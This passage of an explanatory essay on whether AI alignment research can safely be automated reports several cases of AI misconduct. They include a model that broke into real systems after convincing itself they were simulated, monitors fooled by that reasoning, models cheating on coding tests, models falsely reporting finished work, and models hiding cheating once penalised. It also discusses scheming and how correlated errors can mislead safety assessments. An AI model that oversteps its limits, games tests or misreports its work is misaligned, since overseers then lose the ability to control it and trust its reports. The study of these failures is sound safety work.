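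In September 2026 Anthropic withdrew that interpretation after a fuller assessment. It had shown other copies of Mythos 5 each response the model received during the incident, separately and without the rest of the record. These copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

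Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on the model's account of its beliefs.

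The model's reasoning also misled software. Anthropic tested new monitors that read chains of thought for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the incident to test its models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. The improvement is encouraging, but the test cannot show how often these models would make the same claim on the real internet and continue.

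## Could undetected errors make an unsafe model look safe?

Anthropic and OpenAI discovered several of these faults only after releasing the models, and the known harm was limited. A similar fault in the research supporting the release of a much more capable model could do far more damage. Whether companies can safely delegate that research to AI depends largely on how well people can check the AI's work.

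### Research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people can check much of it fairly well. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Did a score improve? | Lowering a model's rate of reward hacking |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding that a model trained on insecure code becomes misaligned |
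| Conceptual research | Thought and argument | Building an overall case that a model is safe |

People have a good record of judging ordinary science, because wrong ideas eventually conflict with data. Their record in philosophy and long-range prediction is much weaker, and experts in those subjects still disagree about basic questions. Carlsmith classifies research by how people check it, not by how hard it is to invent. Relativity therefore doesn't count as conceptual research here, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions.

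Most alignment research that companies now do is experimental, and Carlsmith thinks it is about as easy to judge as biology or physics. Researchers can rerun a model thousands of times and look inside it, and they don't have to wait for cells to grow. Companies also want AI to do reliable research in other sciences, so they have a commercial reason to work out how to check it. But a mistake in a safety case might be impossible to recover from, whereas in most of those fields it wastes time and money.

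People rarely judge a piece of work entirely on its contents. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one, but it would prove little coming from a suspect who could do so easily. Likewise, a scientist reading a colleague's paper usually assumes that the colleague tried to get it right. People have less reason to assume this about an AI agent, so they have to examine its work more closely to be equally confident in it.

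Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental work first, then use it to develop and test better ways of judging conceptual work. But a company would need a safety case for the automated researchers, and Carlsmith concedes that making one is partly conceptual work. Somebody has to combine many different results into one accurate estimate of risk.

### From indirect evidence to a verdict

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute, starts from that task. The paper calls the final estimate of how likely a new model is to be unsafe, drawn from all the available evidence, an *overall safety assessment*. The danger it considers is *scheming*, which is covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. It assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argues that the assessment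 could still be disastrously wrong.

Their argument begins with the fact that nobody can measure alignment directly. A company cannot test a powerful model by giving it a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then have to judge how much these reveal about the powerful model. A model that passes 1,000 honesty tests may be honest or may have recognised the tests, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

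Bowkis and colleagues consider this judgement a *hard-to-supervise task*, meaning one that lacks clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. For example, almost everyone can recognise a bus in a picture, though few people could define exactly what makes it one. By contrast, most nineteenth-century physicists believed, despite a lack of evidence, that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, so they would have marked an AI system's correct answer about how light travels as wrong.

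Agents have to make such judgements even when their work seems routine. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build each scenario, how to interpret the model's response and what to report. Later, agents may invent the measures on which other agents try to improve results. A flaw in one of those measures would be an error shared by every agent that used it.

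### What human approval leaves behind

Developers could train agents for this work by rewarding research that people approve of, but such training removes only the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent's papers contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. If training then removes the same share of each kind, the next papers contain 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. The same reviewers find 9 of these and miss 17.

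The research has improved, but by less than the reviewers would think, because the number of errors they find has fallen by 88% and the number they miss by only 35%. The outcome would be worse if training taught the agent to disguise its obvious errors instead of avoiding them. Similarly, when OpenAI penalised models for writing about cheating, the models often kept cheating without writing about it.

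Bowkis and colleagues accept that human scientists also make mistakes and want their reviewers' approval, but they expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training optimises agents for approval more directly than a career optimises people. Agents also produce more work, so reviewers may have less time for each paper, and some of the agents' arguments may eventually be too difficult for anyone to follow.

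AI mistakes may also be unfamiliar to reviewers. For example, an agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

The paper does not measure whether AI-written alignment research contains more hidden errors than human research. It cites tests from April 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples, but people caught this misbehaviour. The best support for the claim that AI research contains more hidden errors is that AI models' errors are more correlated than those of human forecasters, though researchers have measured this on forecasts and factual questions, not on judgements about alignment.

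The argument does not depend on AI being worse than people. If human safety research has the same hidden errors, that is a reason to doubt human assessments as well as AI ones.

### When the correction comes too late

Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose the mistake. Experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 eventually persuaded physicists to give up the aether, and their belief in it had done little harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not have time to correct their mistakes this way, because a company could release a misaligned model before anyone discovers that the safety assessment was wrong.

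Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but it could kill them. Testing it in a dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a person.

Some tasks let developers test an AI system in stages. A developer who wants a system to make money can let it trade with imaginary money, then with real money. Each stage gives more direct feedback at greater risk, but the developer can usually recover from the losses. Griffin doubts that alignment has stages like these, because nobody could retrain a misaligned superintelligence after its release caused a catastrophe.

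A commenter on Griffin's post replied that AI progress has been fast but continuous, and that the gaps between models are shrinking as companies release them more often. If so, a company that misjudged a model's safety might at first release one only slightly more dangerous than the last, and could learn from the result. Something like this happened in 2026, when Anthropic found that its models had broken into real systems during tests. It corrected the tests and later corrected its explanation of what had gone wrong.

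This reply works well for failures that are visible while still small, but less well for scheming, because a scheming model may behave well until it can do serious harm. Detection may also be too slow. Anthropic's records had contained evidence of the break-ins for months before anyone noticed, and if AI accelerates AI research, a company might train several new models in that time.

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents also helps to assess the next, so an early error could affect all later assessments. As an illustration, if each of ten successive assessments had an independent 2% chance of clearing a scheming model, the chance that at least one would do so is about 18%.

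### Ten correct papers and one false assumption

The danger discussed so far is that individual results are wrong, which Bowkis and colleagues call an output-level failure. In what they call an aggregation-level failure, every result is correct, including its stated uncertainty, but somebody combines the results wrongly.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. They give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much this shared assumption could matter.

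Suppose each paper is certain to come out favourable if the model is not scheming, and has a one-in-three chance of doing so if it is. Before reading the papers, an assessor thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If the papers are independent, a scheming model would get ten favourable results with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. Because the starting odds are even, the probability that the model is scheming is now

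(1/59,049) / (1 + 1/59,049) ≈ 0.002%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that in this case all ten papers would look favourable whether or not the model was scheming. A scheming model would then get ten favourable results with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/59,049), which is almost exactly 0.1. The probability that the model is scheming becomes

0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

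This is more than 5,000 times the first answer, although the papers and their results are the same. The gap grows with the number of papers:

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if a shared assumption may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 9.1% |

After about five papers, more research of the same kind is nearly worthless, however quickly agents can produce it. Testing the theory itself would help much more. If researchers could reduce the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the same ten papers would leave a 1% chance of scheming. Ten favourable results are also weak evidence against the theory. A false theory guarantees them, so seeing them raises the probability that it is false from 10% to 18%.

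The assessor can go wrong even if every paper states its doubt about the theory. Each paper would then correctly report, for its own result, that a scheming model has a 40% chance of a favourable result (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) instead of 33%. But if the assessor multiplies the ten figures together, the chance of scheming comes out at 0.01%, which is still almost 900 times too low. Multiplying treats one doubt that all the papers share as ten separate doubts, which are very unlikely to all be true.

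An assessor might try to compensate by giving AI-written papers less weight. If each counts for half as much, the ten papers count as five, and the estimate is 0.4%. But agents could write ten more and bring the estimate back down to 0.002%. A cautious assessor therefore needs to limit how much all the papers together can lower the estimate, as well as how much each one can.

Investors made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. Models for pricing bundles of mortgages relied on data from years when house prices only rose, so they underestimated how many borrowers might default at once.

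Safety engineers use Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and the technique could help here. It would give the right answer in the ten-paper example if somebody had listed the shared theory and assigned it a realistic chance of being false. But it cannot account for an assumption nobody has noticed. The dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, all the papers that assumed it could not do so would fail together.

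Assessors could rely on fewer papers to simplify the dependencies. But with thousands of papers to choose from, they might need an agent to pick the important ones, and then the assessment would depend on that agent's judgement.

### Keeping to tasks with a score

Jan Leike, whose 2022 proposal inspired much of the work on automating alignment research, thinks this research can largely avoid tasks that are hard to supervise. He argues in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers have already made much of the field measurable. They can measure how well a strong model learns from a weak one, how often a model misbehaves in an automated audit, and how well safeguards withstand automated attacks. In Anthropic's audits, simple changes to training reduced harmful actions by models working as agents to almost zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

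Leike also argues that experts could still understand the work of an automated researcher about as capable as they are, because the work would be in their own field. But he admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard-to-supervise tasks, even though its research on overseeing AI focused on them for much of 2025.

In their August 2026 trial, Chen and colleagues responded directly to the warning from Bowkis and colleagues by using benchmarks rather than a reader's opinion to judge whether a method worked. This makes wrong individual results less likely, but they caution that their findings may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. They also did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model might well undergo.

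Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast failures that have no benchmark. It would learn from past generations of models by predicting each one's failures from what researchers knew about its predecessor. The forecasts could help developers decide what to test next, but they would probably be least reliable for failures unlike any in earlier models.

Measurable tasks still require judgement. Even if agents made a model pass every benchmark, somebody would have to decide whether that meant the model was safe to release. A commenter on Leike's post adds that agents make small judgements throughout their work, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so there is no separate "fuzzy" part that people could take out and check.

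The comment also warns that one model's errors of judgement would be correlated throughout the research. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting findings many times, but this would not expose these errors.

### Is checking easier than inventing?

Leike's plan depends on people finding research easier to evaluate than to produce. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) supports this with an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees judged the same papers. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, even though four reviews take about 12 hours in total and writing a paper takes at least 1,000.

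Agreement of 77% is less impressive than it sounds. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and at 77% agreement each would still reject almost half of the papers the other accepted. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right, since two committees that miss the same flaw could both accept the paper.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* challenges the broader principle that checking work is easier than producing it. It argues that people who find this obvious are usually thinking of problems with easily checked answers, such as equations. Leike recognises exceptions, including work that a malicious system has designed to mislead its reviewer. For example, someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who had never heard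 of this trick would miss it. Reviewers who think a program is too dangerous to run may find rewriting it easier than looking for a hidden flaw.

Reviewers have an important advantage because they can reject work without proving it wrong. If they accept only what they fully understand, they will probably slow progress rather than create false confidence. But this protects them only when they realise that they don't understand something, so the most dangerous errors are in work that seems clear.

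More capable models might make people better judges. Leike cites an early experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that today's models are already fairly capable and well aligned, so they can monitor the next generation. Help from models should reduce mistakes that people make and models do not, but it will help less with mistakes that two generations of models share.

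### Training on easier tasks

If human approval is an unreliable guide, developers could train agents on related tasks that people can mark correctly and hope that the skill carries over. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the real task is to design an experiment that shows whether a model is honest. An easier task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because developers can mark those predictions automatically. An agent that learns to do this well may come to understand what makes models honest. But if the existing tests are flawed, it may just learn to predict their flawed results.

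Carlsmith proposes using problems of increasing difficulty to study how well an agent's skills carry over to harder problems. Suppose people can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Developers could train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it at level 3.

The weakness is that at level 3, unlike level 2, nobody can tell which answers are correct. At levels 1 and 2 the markers are right, so an agent that has learned to give correct answers scores the same as one that has learned to give answers the markers believe. The two agents would differ only at level 3. Success is hard to predict from one task to another, even when people can mark both. In the April 2026 trial, the agents' best method worked much less well on computer code than on mathematics.

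Developers could close this gap with a theory that reliably predicts how training carries over, but no such theory exists yet. In the meantime, they can test the method on tasks that are hard for some people but not for others. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help, and string theorists would check whether they had succeeded. For the hardest alignment questions, however, there may be no experts who can check the answers.

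### Breaking a judgement into parts

The other main remedy is *scalable oversight*, which uses AI to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. Many versions split a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each attacks the weakest step in the other's argument. A person then has to judge only the disputed step.

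Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions. One is that some of those questions remain difficult. Someone might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model shows about a new one, and experts could disagree about that too. Splitting still helps if each part is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, no matter how small their tasks were.

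The other obstacle is combining the answers. Correct steps guarantee a correct conclusion in a deductive argument, but each part of a safety assessment yields a probability, and the ten-paper example shows how ten correct probabilities can combine into a badly wrong total. Existing methods were not built to combine probabilities like these. Researchers could at least measure the problem by having agents forecast sets of related events whose outcomes are already known, which would show whether agents account for the connections between the events.

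Bowkis and colleagues also suggest condensing a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. They would score the new studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. This would not remove a mistake shared by the original papers. If those papers all depended on a false theory, the best-scoring studies would lead the other agent to the same false conclusions.

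Another option is to automate less. In the discussion of *Automation collapse*, one participant notes that there are no well-developed arguments that people can recognise when automated safety research is correct. The participant suggests that if someone found such an argument, it might also apply to a more restricted system, where people design more of the structure and analysis is easier.

Companies can act on some of this before anyone solves these problems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that several teams try to break every important safety claim, and that institutions reward this work at least as highly as original discoveries. In the ten-paper example, such a team would do the most good by challenging the papers' shared theory instead of repeating the experiments. It would need to notice that the papers share a theory, which may be easier for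 people who do not believe the theory.
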